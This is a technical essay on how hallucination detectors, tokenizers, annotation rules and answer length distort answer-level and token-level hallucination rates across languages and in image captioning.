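The answer-level test is easier to pass because the detector doesn't have to locate the error. If an answer has a wrong date in its first sentence and the detector flags only a correct name in its last, the answer counts as a success even though the flagged text doesn't overlap the error. Span boundaries are also partly subjective. RAGTruth's two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whole answers but only 78.8% on spans.

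A detector's scores also depend on how common errors are. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the share of items that are faulty, which is far higher for answers than for words. When Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4-turbo to find hallucinations in the business descriptions, it caught every faulty description with a precision of 64.3%. Its F1 was 78.3 for whole descriptions but 28.2 for spans.

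A starker case is Kovács and colleagues' test set of answers to programming requests, in which 50.3% of the answers contain an error. Flagging every answer would therefore give an F1 of 0.67. MiniCheck-7B, a fact-checking model, got the same score, with a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1.00. The original LettuceDetect, trained only on natural-language answers, had an F1 of 0.68 on answers but 0.17 on spans, so its answer-level score alone would make it look usable.

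A detector can score higher than another on answers but lower on spans. The 2026 detector reaches an F1 of 81.8 on RAGTruth answers, above LettuceDetect's 79.2, but its span F1 is slightly lower, at 57.4 against 58.9. A study that reports both answer-level and token-level hallucination rates therefore needs the detector's answer and span F1 scores.

### How false positives add up

Let f be the false positive rate, the chance that the detector flags a correct token, and let r be its recall on hallucinated tokens. If the true token-level rate is T, the detector reports

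T reported = r × T + f × (1 − T)

This formula does not depend on answer length, so with f at 0.1%, false positives add about 0.1 percentage points to the token-level rate whether answers have 20 tokens or 600.

In a fully correct answer of n tokens, false flags add up in the same way as a model's errors over sentences. If the detector's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

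| Tokens in a correct answer | Added to the token-level rate | Correct answers flagged, independent mistakes | Correct answers flagged, mistakes in runs of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 points | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.1 points | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 0.1 points | 25.9% | 3.0% |
| 600 | 0.1 points | 45.1% | 5.8% |

The last column shows that the problem is smaller when false flags cluster. If they come in runs of c tokens, a run starts at any given token with a probability of only about f/c, so f/c replaces f in the formula. Runs of this length are plausible. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* reports that in RAGTruth's human labels, the word after a hallucinated word is also hallucinated 90.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% after a correct word. A detector trained on such labels will probably also make its mistakes in runs.

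LettuceDetect's scores allow a rough check. Niu and colleagues report test-set rates for four models, and for these models hallucinated answers are about a sixth less common in the test set than in the whole collection. If the same reduction applies throughout, about 36% of test answers contain a hallucination and about 4.5% of all test text is hallucinated. The detector's precision and recall then imply that it wrongly flags about 1.4% of correct text and 11% of fully correct answers. If mistakes at the 1.4% rate were independent, the detector would have flagged 84% of correct answers of average length. Part of the difference arises because the mistakes cluster. The rest comes from false flags in answers that also contain a real error, such as a flagged span that runs a few words too far.

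A detector that flags even 11% of correct answers greatly inflates the measured rate when the model being tested makes few mistakes. Suppose the detector also finds 78% of faulty answers. A model with a true answer-level rate of 5% would then appear to have a rate of 14%, and one with a true rate of 20% would appear to have a rate of 24%. Most of the first model's flagged answers would be correct, and the second model's rate would appear to be 1.7 times the first's instead of four times.

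### Missed hallucinations

Misses lower the token-level rate in direct proportion. A detector that finds 54% of hallucinated text, as LettuceDetect does, underestimates the rate by 46% unless false positives make up some of the difference. Misses affect the answer-level rate less when answers contain several errors, because detecting any one of them is enough to flag the answer. If the detector has an independent 54% chance of finding each hallucinated span, it misses 46% of answers with one error but only 10% of those with three.

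LettuceDetect's results show the effect. The detector finds less of the hallucinated text in business descriptions (56%) than in answers to questions (62%), yet it catches more of the faulty descriptions (87%) than of the faulty answers (75%). Faulty descriptions have 2.2 hallucinated spans on average, faulty answers have 1.7, and faulty summaries have only 1.2. The detector misses 44% of the faulty summaries.

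Long answers push up the reported answer-level rate because they give the detector more chances to flag correct text and because it is less likely to miss every error they contain. Short answers have neither problem, but when the detector misses an error in a one-line answer, that error usually drops out of both the token-level and answer-level rates.

### When the detector is weaker in one language

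Suppose a model hallucinates 2% of tokens and 10% of answers in both English and a second language. Each answer has 50 tokens, and the detector finds every real error. Its false positive rate per token is 0.05% in English and 0.5% in the second language, where it had less training text. If its mistakes are independent, the reported token-level rates are 2.0% in English and 2.5% in the second language. The reported answer-level rates are 12% and 30%, an 18-point gap caused entirely by the detector.

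A detector that is weaker in one language can also hide a gap between languages. If it finds 80% of hallucinated text in English and 40% in the second language, the misses alone will halve the second language's measured token-level rate relative to English. Thoresen and Smart expect the opposite bias in their own results, and warn that false positives may inflate their rates in lower-resource languages.

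The scores in KR Labs' *LettuceDetect Goes Multilingual* show such a gap. The company translated RAGTruth into six languages with Google's Gemma 3 and carried over the hallucinated-span labels, so the true answer-level rate should be nearly the same in all six. It then trained a detector for each language. The number of flagged answers divided by the number of faulty ones equals recall divided by precision. This ratio can also be used to correct a reported rate. The last column gives it for the larger of the two detectors.

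| Language | Precision | Recall | F1 | Reported rate / true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 78.9 | 75.7 | 77.3 | 0.96 |
| French | 67.1 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 1.20 |
| German | 77.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 0.95 |
| Italian | 76.7 | 72.9 | 74.7 | 0.95 |
| Spanish | 76.3 | 70.4 | 73.3 | 0.92 |
| Polish | 77.2 | 69.4 | 73.1 | 0.90 |

The French and Polish detectors have the same F1, but the French one would give an answer-level rate a third higher on the same answers. F1 doesn't show this difference because it counts false flags and missed hallucinations equally. GPT-4.1-mini, which KR Labs prompted for comparison, had a much lower F1 of about 60 in every language, and it would multiply the rate by between 2.0 and 2.2. Because that factor varies so little, GPT-4.1-mini would be fairer for comparing these six languages, even though it is less accurate.

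Translated data may be easier for detectors than text that models write directly in the target language. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) introduced PsiloQA, a dataset in 14 languages built without translation. GPT-4o wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia passages in each language. Other models then answered the questions without seeing the passages, so their errors were genuine, and GPT-4o marked the hallucinated spans. Three people checked 100 of the English answers and agreed with GPT-4o about as well as with one another, but the other 13 languages had no such check.

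Rykov and colleagues score detectors by intersection over union, which is the number of characters that both the detector and the reference mark, divided by the number that either marks. The English-trained LettuceDetect scored 43% in English, 17% in Hindi and 56% in Finnish. Their detector, trained on all 14 languages, ranged from 77% in Farsi to 49% in Czech, with English at 71% and German at 55%. These scores do not follow the usual ranking of languages from high-resource to low-resource. German had the fewest examples in PsiloQA, about 1,500, which may matter more than how much German text exists elsewhere. Training on German alone gave 40%, and pooling the languages improved the score in every language except English. The 2026 detector by Kovács and colleagues raised the average over the 14 languages from 62% to 69%.

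Some other detectors do get worse in languages with fewer resources. *MultiHaluDet* (2026), which looks for signs of hallucination in a model's internal states, scored 98.4% in English, 96.2% in French and 78.5% in Amharic on one test with Mistral-7B. The drop from English was smaller for Turkish than for Amharic. *Turk-LettuceDetect* (Taş, El Huseyni and colleagues, 2025) reached an F1 of 72.7 on a machine translation of RAGTruth, about six points below the English detector.

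The best evidence against the view that detectors generally do worse in low-resource languages comes from Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*. They asked four models short factual questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. On capital cities, the models' average accuracy was 64% lower in Bengali than in English, while the score of a detector that uses their internal states was only 6% lower. This small drop depends on training the detector in the language itself, since a similar detector trained only on English lost 30% of its score in Bengali and 35% in Urdu.

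Datta and colleagues measure detectors by AUROC, the probability that a hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a correct one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in Bengali rose by the same amount, AUROC would stay the same, but more correct answers would cross a fixed threshold of 0.5 and be flagged as hallucinated. So AUROC can be stable across languages even when the false positive rate, which affects the hallucination rates, differs widely.

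### Thresholds, short spans and whole-answer checks

Raising the threshold removes false flags but causes more misses, and the right threshold depends on answer length. If mistakes are independent, keeping false flags to 5% of correct answers means wrongly flagging at most 0.26% of tokens for 20-token answers, but at most 0.0085% for 600-token answers. The token-level rate doesn't require such a strict threshold. A higher threshold could be used for the answer-level rate alone, but the two rates would then come from different flags and the identity T = A × L × d would no longer hold.

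Separate thresholds for each language can help if they are set for the right purpose. Rykov and colleagues tuned them by language for three detectors based on the model's uncertainty. In English, Finnish and Hindi, all three had identical overlap scores, although they ranked the tokens differently. Most likely, the thresholds were so low that the detectors flagged every token, which would make both hallucination rates 100%.

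Another option is to ignore very short spans. If false flags are independent, requiring two in a row cuts the share of correct 300-token answers with a flag from 26% to about 0.03%, though the benefit is much smaller if false flags come in runs. Single-word spans make up 10.5% of the spans in RAGTruth but only about 1% of the hallucinated words, so the token-level rate would hardly change. The answer-level rate would no longer count answers whose only error is one wrong word, so the rule is unsuitable for one-line answers, where the error may be a single year. The minimum length should also be set in words or characters, since a word that is one token in English may be three in another language. *CORTEX* instead smooths the scores along the text so that an isolated high score counts for less. Classifying whole sentences would also leave fewer chances for a false flag, but Verdha (2025), in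 *Multilingual Hallucination Detection for RAG Applications*, found a sentence-level detector less effective than a token-level one.

The most direct remedy is to have people check complete answers in each language and count how many correct ones the detector flags. This count reflects the effects of clustering and answer length without any assumptions, provided the answers are as long as those in the comparison. Existing multilingual data contain too few correct answers for this. In the multilingual evaluation in *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026), the human-marked sets have three to seven hallucination-free answers per language. Even if a detector flagged none of seven correct answers, its false positive rate could still be as high as 35%. Measuring a rate of 5% to within two percentage points takes about 460 correct answers in each language.

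## Tokens or characters as the unit: parallel sentences and Mu-SHROOM

Even with a perfect detector, the token-level rate would depend on the tokenizer, because a token covers less text in some languages than in others. Thoresen and Smart suspect that this inflates the token-level rates of lower-resource languages, but their argument fits the answer-level rate better. Counting characters instead of tokens removes the tokenizer from the calculation, but it creates a new problem for languages such as Chinese, in which the same content takes far fewer characters than in English.

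### Why some languages need more tokens

Most tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) compared seven tokenizers with vocabularies ranging from about 50,000 to 262,000 tokens. Common strings become single tokens, and rare ones stay in pieces. The samples usually contain far more English than Bulgarian or Icelandic, so a common English word is often one token while its Bulgarian equivalent takes several.

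The number of tokens also depends on the script. An English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two, and a Chinese or Burmese character usually three, so a character too rare to have its own token takes more than one token. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, report that the Bulgarian word for "why" has four letters but takes six tokens in GPT-2. In GPT-4, one word for "you" in Shan, a language of Myanmar, takes nine tokens, while the English word takes one.

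A larger vocabulary doesn't necessarily mean fewer tokens per word. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) compares how six tokenizers split the Ukrainian word for "responsibility". Llama 3.3 uses four tokens and Qwen3 uses nine, although Qwen3 has the larger vocabulary. Ovcharov attributes this to Qwen3 reserving less of its vocabulary for Ukrainian.

The amount of training text also explains only part of the difference between languages. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) found that tokenizers trained in the same way still compress some languages better than others. Training them on translations of the same text made little difference, but allowing tokens to span the spaces between words narrowed the gaps substantially.

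### Measurements on the same sentences

Thoresen and Smart base their suspicion on *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2020), which measured tokens per word in nine languages. Multilingual BERT, an early model covering 104 languages, used the fewest tokens per word in English and many more in Arabic, Finnish, Korean, Russian and Turkish. But the sentences came from a different collection in each language, so their subject and style also varied. To avoid this, *The African Language Tax* (2026) uses only translations of the same text.

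Petrov and colleagues did the same with 2,000 Wikipedia sentences that people had translated into 200 languages. GPT-4's tokenizer produced 1.58 times as many tokens for German as for English, 2.64 times as many for Bulgarian, 3.04 for Arabic and 15 for Shan. GPT-2's tokenizer produced 2.14, 5.51, 4.40 and almost 19 times as many, respectively.

More recent tokenizers still show large gaps. Ovcharov ran six of them on another set of translated sentences, with these results in tokens per word:

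| Language | Mean of six tokenizers | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.23 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| German | 1.76 | 1.55 | 1.98 |
| Danish | 1.87 | 1.72 | 2.04 |
| Polish | 2.25 | 1.88 | 2.60 |
| Ukrainian | 2.66 | 2.16 | 3.62 |
| Finnish | 2.99 | 2.61 | 3.41 |
| Greek | 3.09 | 2.29 | 5.73 |

German and Danish have similar numbers of tokens per word, so tokenization is unlikely to explain the large difference between their hallucination rates in Thoresen and Smart's benchmark. Ovcharov did not measure Icelandic. Languages outside Europe can take far more tokens per word. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) reports that Odia, an Indian language, takes 16.8 with Llama 3.1, 13.6 with Qwen3 and 4.1 with a tokenizer designed for Indian scripts.

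The languages most affected vary by tokenizer. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 with the median model on Wikipedia articles in the 24 official languages of the European Union. Claude used 50% more tokens per word on average, but the difference was only 11% in Bulgarian and reached 92% in German. German has a lot of text online, so a high token count doesn't reliably indicate a low-resource language.

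Tokens per word can also exaggerate the difference between languages. The Finnish word *talossani* means "in my house". If the Finnish word and the English phrase each take three tokens, Finnish has three times as many tokens per word but the same number for the same meaning. *The African Language Tax* warns of similar distortions in Kinyarwanda and isiXhosa, which also build long words from many parts, so it also reports tokens relative to characters and bytes.

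### Does finer splitting raise the token-level rate?

Thoresen and Smart argue that a low-resource language gives the detector more tokens for the same content, and so more chances to flag something. But the token-level rate is a ratio, and finer splitting increases both the flagged tokens and the total. If an answer has ten words and two are wrong, the detector flags 2 of 10 tokens at one token per word and 4 of 20 at two tokens per word. The rate is 20% in both cases.

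The rate changes only if the wrong words split differently from the correct ones. If the two wrong words take four tokens each and the other eight take two each, 8 of 24 tokens are flagged, or 33%. In general, let w be the share of words that are hallucinated, and let r be the average number of tokens in a hallucinated word divided by the average number in a correct word. Then

T / (1 − T) = r × w / (1 − w)

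The left side is the odds that a token is flagged, and the fraction on the right is the odds that a word is flagged. The language's overall number of tokens per word cancels out, leaving only r. In the example, the odds for words are 2 to 8, or 0.25, and r is 2, so the odds for tokens are 0.5, a rate of 33%.

Hallucinated words could well have more tokens than average, since models often get names wrong, and rare names split into more pieces than words like "the" or "was". This may inflate the rate most in English, where nearly everything except names stays whole. Suppose 5% of words are hallucinated in both English and a second language, and all of them are names:

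| | Tokens per correct word | Tokens per hallucinated word | r | Token-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 13.6% |
| Second language | 3 | 4 | 1.3 | 6.6% |

The second language is split more finely but has the lower token-level rate, the opposite of what Thoresen and Smart expect. These numbers are invented, and r could just as easily be higher in the second language if its tokenizer handles everyday words well but breaks foreign names into single letters. The direction of the bias can't be determined from tokens per word alone, so someone would have to measure the splitting of hallucinated and correct words separately.

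The bias would have to be large to explain the whole gap between English and Icelandic in Thoresen and Smart's results. Among their five models, Cogito-Llama-70B has the smallest gap, with token-level rates of 2% in English and 15% in Icelandic. The odds that a token is flagged are 8.6 times as high in Icelandic, or at least 6.6 times allowing for rounding. If the model got the same share of words wrong in both languages, r would have to be higher in Icelandic by the same factor. This is hardly plausible, especially in a benchmark with such short answers. When the whole answer is a date or a name, correct and wrong answers contain the same kinds of words, so r should be close to 1.

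Splitting is also a poor explanation for the odd result for Qwen3-0.6B, whose token-level rate doubles from Danish to Icelandic while its answer-level rate hardly rises. For splitting alone to produce the token-level increase, r would have to be about 2.7 times as high in Icelandic as in Danish. The detector used the same tokenizer for all five models, yet the two rates disagree in this way only for Qwen3-0.6B. The cause seems more likely to be a difference in how much of each answer the model gets wrong, or in how long its faulty answers are, though it might instead make mistakes in unusual words that split into many pieces.

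### Whose tokenizer counts

Thoresen and Smart pass each finished answer to their detector, mmBERT-small, which splits it with its own tokenizer and labels the resulting tokens. The tokenizer of the model that wrote the answer therefore doesn't affect the rate. For example, Qwen3's rate is the same whether it wrote an Icelandic name in three tokens or eight.

Using one tokenizer for every model is also fairer. If each model's answers were split by that model's own tokenizer, two models could write the same words and get different token-level rates. Some models' tokenizers are also not public. Anthropic has not published the one for Claude Opus 4.8, so *Language Equality has a Price* had to use a service that returns only a text's token count. That is not enough for flagging tokens, which requires knowing where each one begins and ends.

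Coarse tokens can also make errors look larger, because Thoresen and Smart flag a token if any part of it lies in a hallucinated span. In a German sentence where only the month in *Maiausgabe* ("May issue") is wrong, the whole word is flagged if the tokenizer keeps it as one token. Splitting it into *Mai* and *ausgabe* lowers the flagged share, because only *Mai* is flagged.

If the flags are correct, the answer-level rate does not depend on how the text is split into tokens. An answer with one wrong name counts as one flagged answer whether the name has one token or ten. Splitting can affect this rate only by causing detector errors, which it can do in two ways.

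First, more tokens give the detector more chances to flag a correct answer by mistake, just as longer answers do. At Ovcharov's averages, a correct 100-word answer has 123 tokens in English and 299 in Finnish. If each correct token independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flagged, the detector would flag 12% of such answers in English and 26% in Finnish. If the detector instead misjudges whole words and flags all their tokens together, the number of tokens per word doesn't affect how many correct answers it flags.

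Second, a detector may work less well in a language when its tokenizer breaks up the words. Rust and colleagues trained models on the same text with two tokenizers, one made for the language and one shared by 104 languages. The dedicated tokenizer did better in 38 of 48 comparisons across five languages and several tasks, including question answering and finding names in text. None of the tasks was hallucination detection, but a detector built on the same kind of model could have the same weakness. Its extra mistakes would distort both rates, and the token-level rate could go up or down depending on whether false flags or misses were more common.

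### Marking characters in 14 languages

A study can avoid depending on a tokenizer by marking hallucinations in characters. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes Mu-SHROOM, a competition to find hallucinated spans in language models' answers in 14 languages, which received 2,618 submissions from 43 teams. For the reference data, annotators highlighted the hallucinated parts of each answer and were asked to mark the fewest characters that would need to change to make it correct. Each answer had at least three annotators, but some Spanish and Chinese answers had up to six, and some English answers had up to twelve.

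The annotators often disagreed, and the organisers recorded the disagreement. Each character has a soft label, the share of annotators who marked it as hallucinated. If nine of twelve annotators mark a name and four mark the adjective before it, the characters in the name have a soft label of 0.75 and those in the adjective 0.33. Each character also has a yes-or-no label, which is yes only if a majority marked it. In this example, only the characters in the name are labelled as hallucinated.

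Mu-SHROOM scores detectors against both the majority's marks and the soft labels. The first score is the intersection over union that Rykov and colleagues also used, calculated against the majority's marks for each answer and then averaged. An answer scores 1 if neither the majority nor the detector marks anything in it. The second score is a rank correlation between the detector's probability for each character and the soft label. A detector gets a high correlation if it gives the name the highest probability, the adjective a lower one, and the rest of the sentence the lowest. Like AUROC, this score depends only on the order of the probabilities, so a good correlation doesn't guarantee an accurate hallucination rate.

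The scores of two simple baselines show how much of the text people marked. A detector that marks every character gets an overlap score on each answer equal to the share of that answer people marked. Its average score is therefore the per-answer share S, counted in characters, which was 19% in Spanish, 35% in English, 48% in Chinese and 54% in Swedish. A detector that marks nothing scores 1 on answers without a majority mark and 0 on all others, so one minus its average score is the answer-level rate, which was 91.4% in Spanish. Dividing 19% by 91.4% gives the average marked share of a faulty Spanish answer, about 21%.

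The organisers picked the answers by hand because they seemed to contain hallucinations, so none of these figures is a hallucination rate in the usual sense. The 91.4% describes how well they picked, and their selection also affects the character shares, since long and obvious errors are easier to notice. We therefore can't conclude that models hallucinate more in Swedish than in Spanish, or even that their errors are longer in Swedish.

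The differences affect how to read the detectors' scores. An overlap of 0.50 would be worse than marking all the text as hallucinated in Swedish, but far better than doing so in Spanish. Annotators also agreed much more in some languages than in others, scoring 0.49 in English, 0.58 in Chinese and 0.87 in Italian on a measure where 1 would mean complete agreement. Detectors are therefore scored against much less certain labels in English than in Italian.

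### One annotator or a majority

Anyone computing rates from such annotations must decide how many people have to mark a character before it counts as hallucinated. Suppose three people check 100 answers of 200 characters each, not selected for their errors. In each of ten answers, all three mark the same 40 characters. In each of 20 others, one person marks a five-character word that the other two consider acceptable.

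| A character counts if marked by | Faulty answers | Answer-level rate | Marked characters, out of 20,000 | Character-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A majority | 10 | 10% | 400 | 2.0% |
| Anyone | 30 | 30% | 500 | 2.5% |

Counting every mark, even one made by a single annotator, triples the answer-level rate but raises the character-level rate by only a quarter. The disputed marks are short, so they add little text, but each falls in an answer that would otherwise count as clean. This effect can't appear in Mu-SHROOM because almost all its answers were already faulty. In Spanish, the answer-level rate rises only from 91.4% under the majority rule to about 98.7% if any mark counts.

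The choice of rule affects the answer-level rate most when annotators disagree about whether an answer contains an error. When they agree that it does but disagree about where the error ends, the choice mainly affects the character-level rate. If two annotators mark only a four-digit year and the third marks the whole 40-character clause, the majority rule counts four characters and the other rule counts 40, but the answer-level rate stays the same because both rules count the answer as wrong.

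If a single annotator's mark is enough to count an answer as hallucinated, a language with more annotators will seem to have more hallucinations. If each annotator wrongly marks something in 10% of correct answers, independently of the others, then at least one of three annotators will do so in 27% of correct answers. The figure is 47% with six annotators and 72% with twelve. English in Mu-SHROOM has more annotators than most languages and low agreement, so counting any mark would probably make it look worse compared with Italian. A majority rule, however, discards a real error that only one careful annotator noticed.

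Averaging the soft labels over all characters avoids the choice. In the table's example, this gives 2.2%, the average of the three people's individual rates. The equivalent answer-level rate is 16.7%, but calculating it requires each person's separate marks. If two words in an answer both have a soft label of one third, you can't tell from the labels whether one person marked both or two people marked one each.

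### Chinese as a test

Once people have agreed on which characters are wrong, the character-level rate doesn't depend on which model wrote the answer or which detector is being tested. Counting characters also avoids the rounding caused by coarse tokens, which is particularly useful in Chinese, where one token often covers more than one character. Gubler found that Kimi K2 uses 0.67 tokens per Chinese character, or about 1.5 characters per token, so the edge of a hallucinated span can easily fall inside a token.

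Counting characters doesn't make languages comparable, however. In Petrov and colleagues' translated sentences, the Chinese versions have only 0.34 times as many characters as the English ones. Some parts of a sentence shrink much more than others, so the share of wrong characters can change. If every part shrank by the same factor, the share would stay the same, just as splitting tokens evenly doesn't change the token-level rate.

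The sentence "The bridge opened in June 2019" is 这座桥于2019年6月通车 in Chinese. Not counting spaces, the English has 25 characters and the Chinese has 13. If only the year is wrong, four characters are wrong in each. If only the structure is wrong, because it is a tunnel, the error is the six-letter word "bridge" in English and the single character 桥 in Chinese.

| Error | Unit | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
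| 2019 | Characters | 16% | 31% |
| | Bytes | 16% | 14% |
| | Words | 17% | 14% |
| Bridge | Characters | 24% | 8% |
| | Bytes | 24% | 10% |
| | Words | 17% | 14% |

The character-level hallucination rate in Chinese is twice the English rate when the year is wrong, but a third of it when the structure is wrong, so no single conversion factor could correct both. Counting bytes instead brings the two rates close together for the year but not for the structure. It would also create new differences for other languages, since Burmese needs 3.5 times as many bytes as English for the same text. The answer-level rate is the same in Chinese and English for either error.

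Counting words gives the most consistent results in the table, but it requires a definition of a word, and written Chinese doesn't mark word boundaries with spaces. Splitting at spaces would make the whole Chinese sentence one word, so either error would make it 100% wrong. Measurements of tokenizers have the same problem. *Beyond Fertility* (2025) reports the highest number of tokens per word for Chinese and partly attributes it to the missing word boundaries, while *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) calls the measure undefined for scripts without spaces. *Language Equality has a Price* and Gubler count characters in Chinese instead, and Gubler warns against comparing the results with those for languages counted in words.

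Programs that divide Chinese text into words follow different rules. In the table, 2019年 ("the year 2019") and 6月 ("June") count as one word each, which makes seven words. If a program separates the numbers from 年 and 月, there are nine, and the share for either error falls from 14% to 11%. A word-level rate for Chinese therefore depends on the program that finds the words, much as a token-level rate depends on the tokenizer. Some later studies count false claims instead, which avoids this problem because the sentence makes the same claims in both languages.

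## The same model at two answer lengths: image captions

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR, a pair of scores for captions that mention objects missing from the image. The object-level score, which counts objects instead of words, is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image. The caption-level score is the share of captions with at least one such object, which makes it an answer-level rate. A model can describe the same image briefly or at length, so captions show how length alone affects both scores.

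### How CHAIR counts

CHAIR uses word matching, not a trained detector, to find mentions of 80 kinds of object that people have labelled in MSCOCO, a large collection of photographs with human-written captions. A program splits each generated caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and matches the words to objects with a list of synonyms, so "player" counts as a person. It treats "hot dog" as one item so that the word "dog" isn't counted as an animal.

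The program then checks each object against both the labels and the human captions. The labels include dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables. Caption writers often leave out objects that the labels include. Checking against only one source would therefore count more correct mentions as hallucinations.

In one example, a system wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" about a picture with no bench. One of the three objects is wrong, so the caption's object-level score is 33%, and the caption counts as faulty. CHAIR ignores wrong colours, invented actions and objects outside its list of 80, so a caption with no errors by this measure may still be wrong. The identity T = A × L × d still holds if we count mentioned objects instead of tokens.

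The two scores already ranked some systems differently in 2018. Rohrbach and colleagues tested a system trained to write captions that a second network could not tell from human ones, which had a caption-level score of 8.2% and an object-level score of 6.5%. Another system, which focused on image regions picked out by an object detector, scored 8.3% and 5.9%. The second system was therefore better at the object level but slightly worse at the caption level, although the caption-level gap of 0.1 points means very little.

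### One model, three caption limits

Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, asked LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model from 2023, to describe 400 MSCOCO images in detail. They stopped it after 64, 80 or 128 tokens. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the expected caption-level score if errors were independent and each word were as likely to introduce a false object as in the 64-token captions.

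| Limit | Mean length | Object-level score | Caption-level score | Caption-level score predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 49.5 words | 10.7% | 28.0% | – |
| 80 tokens | 60.8 words | 13.8% | 36.5% | 33.2% |
| 128 tokens | 84.2 words | 17.9% | 51.3% | 42.8% |

The captions at the longest limit were 70% longer than those at the shortest, and the caption-level score was 83% higher. The formula for independent errors explains most of this increase. The model always chose the most likely next token, so each long caption should begin with the same words as the short one. If so, 93 of the 288 captions (32%) that had no false objects at 64 tokens gained one afterwards, whereas a constant error rate predicts 21%.

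The object-level score rose by 68%, almost as much as the caption-level score, even though it already divides by the number of objects. Dividing corrects for the fact that a longer caption has more chances to be wrong, but not for a rise in the chance of error itself. If the later text mentions objects as often as the earlier text, the share of false objects in the added 34.7 words is

(17.9% × 84.2 − 10.7% × 49.5) / 34.7, or about 28%

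The 17.9% score is therefore an average of about 11% in the first part and 28% in the rest. The exact value of the second figure depends on how many objects the later text mentions, but it must be above 17.9% to raise the average that far. The token-level rate depends on length for the same reason, so longer answers in one language can raise that language's rate.

Errors also cluster in some captions. On the same assumption about object mentions, the 128-token captions contain about 2.9 times as many false mentions as the 64-token ones. If these were spread independently, they would affect about 60% of captions instead of 51%. A likely reason for the clustering is that some images repeatedly lead a model to the same false object. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) used five different prompts to get descriptions of each image,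 and only about 30% of the hallucinated objects appeared in just one of the five responses.

Rising error rates and clustering can cancel out in the caption-level score. *Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026) gives scores for Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model, with a decoding method called VAF. When the limit doubled from 32 to 64 tokens, the caption-level score rose from 16.4% to 30.4%. If the captions also doubled in length, independent errors at a constant rate would give 30.1%. The object-level score rose from 6.5% to 10.4%, so the later text was less reliable than the caption-level score alone would suggest.

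*Beyond Single Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison for four models on 500 MSCOCO images, with limits of 64 and 512 tokens. Some of its figures come from earlier papers, so the settings may not be identical.

| Model | Caption-level, 64 | Caption-level, 512 | Object-level, 64 | Object-level, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 24.8% | 51.3% | 8.9% | 16.8% |
| InstructBLIP | 30.3% | 55.6% | 13.9% | 24.2% |
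| MiniGPT-4 | 19.8% | 33.6% | 8.5% | 19.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 24.3% | 42.6% | 8.5% | 14.1% |

Both scores rise for every model, but by different amounts. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT are almost level on captions at 64 tokens and nearly nine points apart at 512, so a comparison at one limit may not hold at another. At 512 tokens, MiniGPT-4 has the lowest caption-level score of the four but a higher object-level score than either LLaVA model, which would happen if it mentioned fewer objects per caption. Zheng and colleagues' results fit that explanation, since MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 scored almost the same at the object level in their test (14.7% and 14.6%) but 39.6% and 52.2% at the caption level.

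A larger model shows the effect too. In a test on only 100 images, *Revis* (2026) found that the caption-level hallucination rate of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL rose from 9% at 64 tokens to 22% at 128 and 52% at 512. A smaller version of the model had a rate of 31% at 512 tokens, perhaps because it writes less.

### Where in an answer the errors fall

Even in the 2018 captions, which averaged nine words, hallucinated objects came at about the sixth word. This is weak evidence that later text is less reliable, because many objects in English captions tend to come near the end anyway. In much longer captions, Zheng and colleagues found that an object's relative position alone distinguished hallucinated objects from real ones with an AUROC of about 0.71 for all three models they tested, where 0.5 would be chance.

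They argue that length itself is not the cause. When they cropped the images to about a third of their area, or put two sentences of description into the prompt and asked for other details, hallucinations appeared earlier. In both cases the model had fewer recognisable objects left to describe. This resembles the facts exhaustion that Zhao and colleagues found in biographies. The cause makes little difference to the scores, because a model asked for a longer description of the same image will still run out of things it can see clearly.

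Zhao and colleagues also measured accuracy by position in GPT-4o's biographies. Most of the decline came right after the first sentence, which was 97.1% accurate. The second was 92.0% accurate, and all sentences after the first averaged 90.8%. In another test, they asked for a 200-word section on a person's career after a section on their early life. The career section was about 92.5% accurate whether 100 or 400 words came before it. Starting a new topic gave the model fresh facts, so a long answer that covers many topics may not get worse towards the end. Accuracy also fell less with length on general subjects such as viruses, from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

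Summaries don't all follow this pattern. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) divided long summaries into five equal parts and scored how well the source document supported each part, with 1 as the maximum. For Wikipedia articles of about 3,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.75 in the first part to 0.58 in the last, while Mistral 7B's rose from 0.73 to 0.83. The scores for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o mini mostly fell, as Llama's did. If a model behaves like Mistral, longer answers could lower its token-level rate while still raising its answer-level rate.

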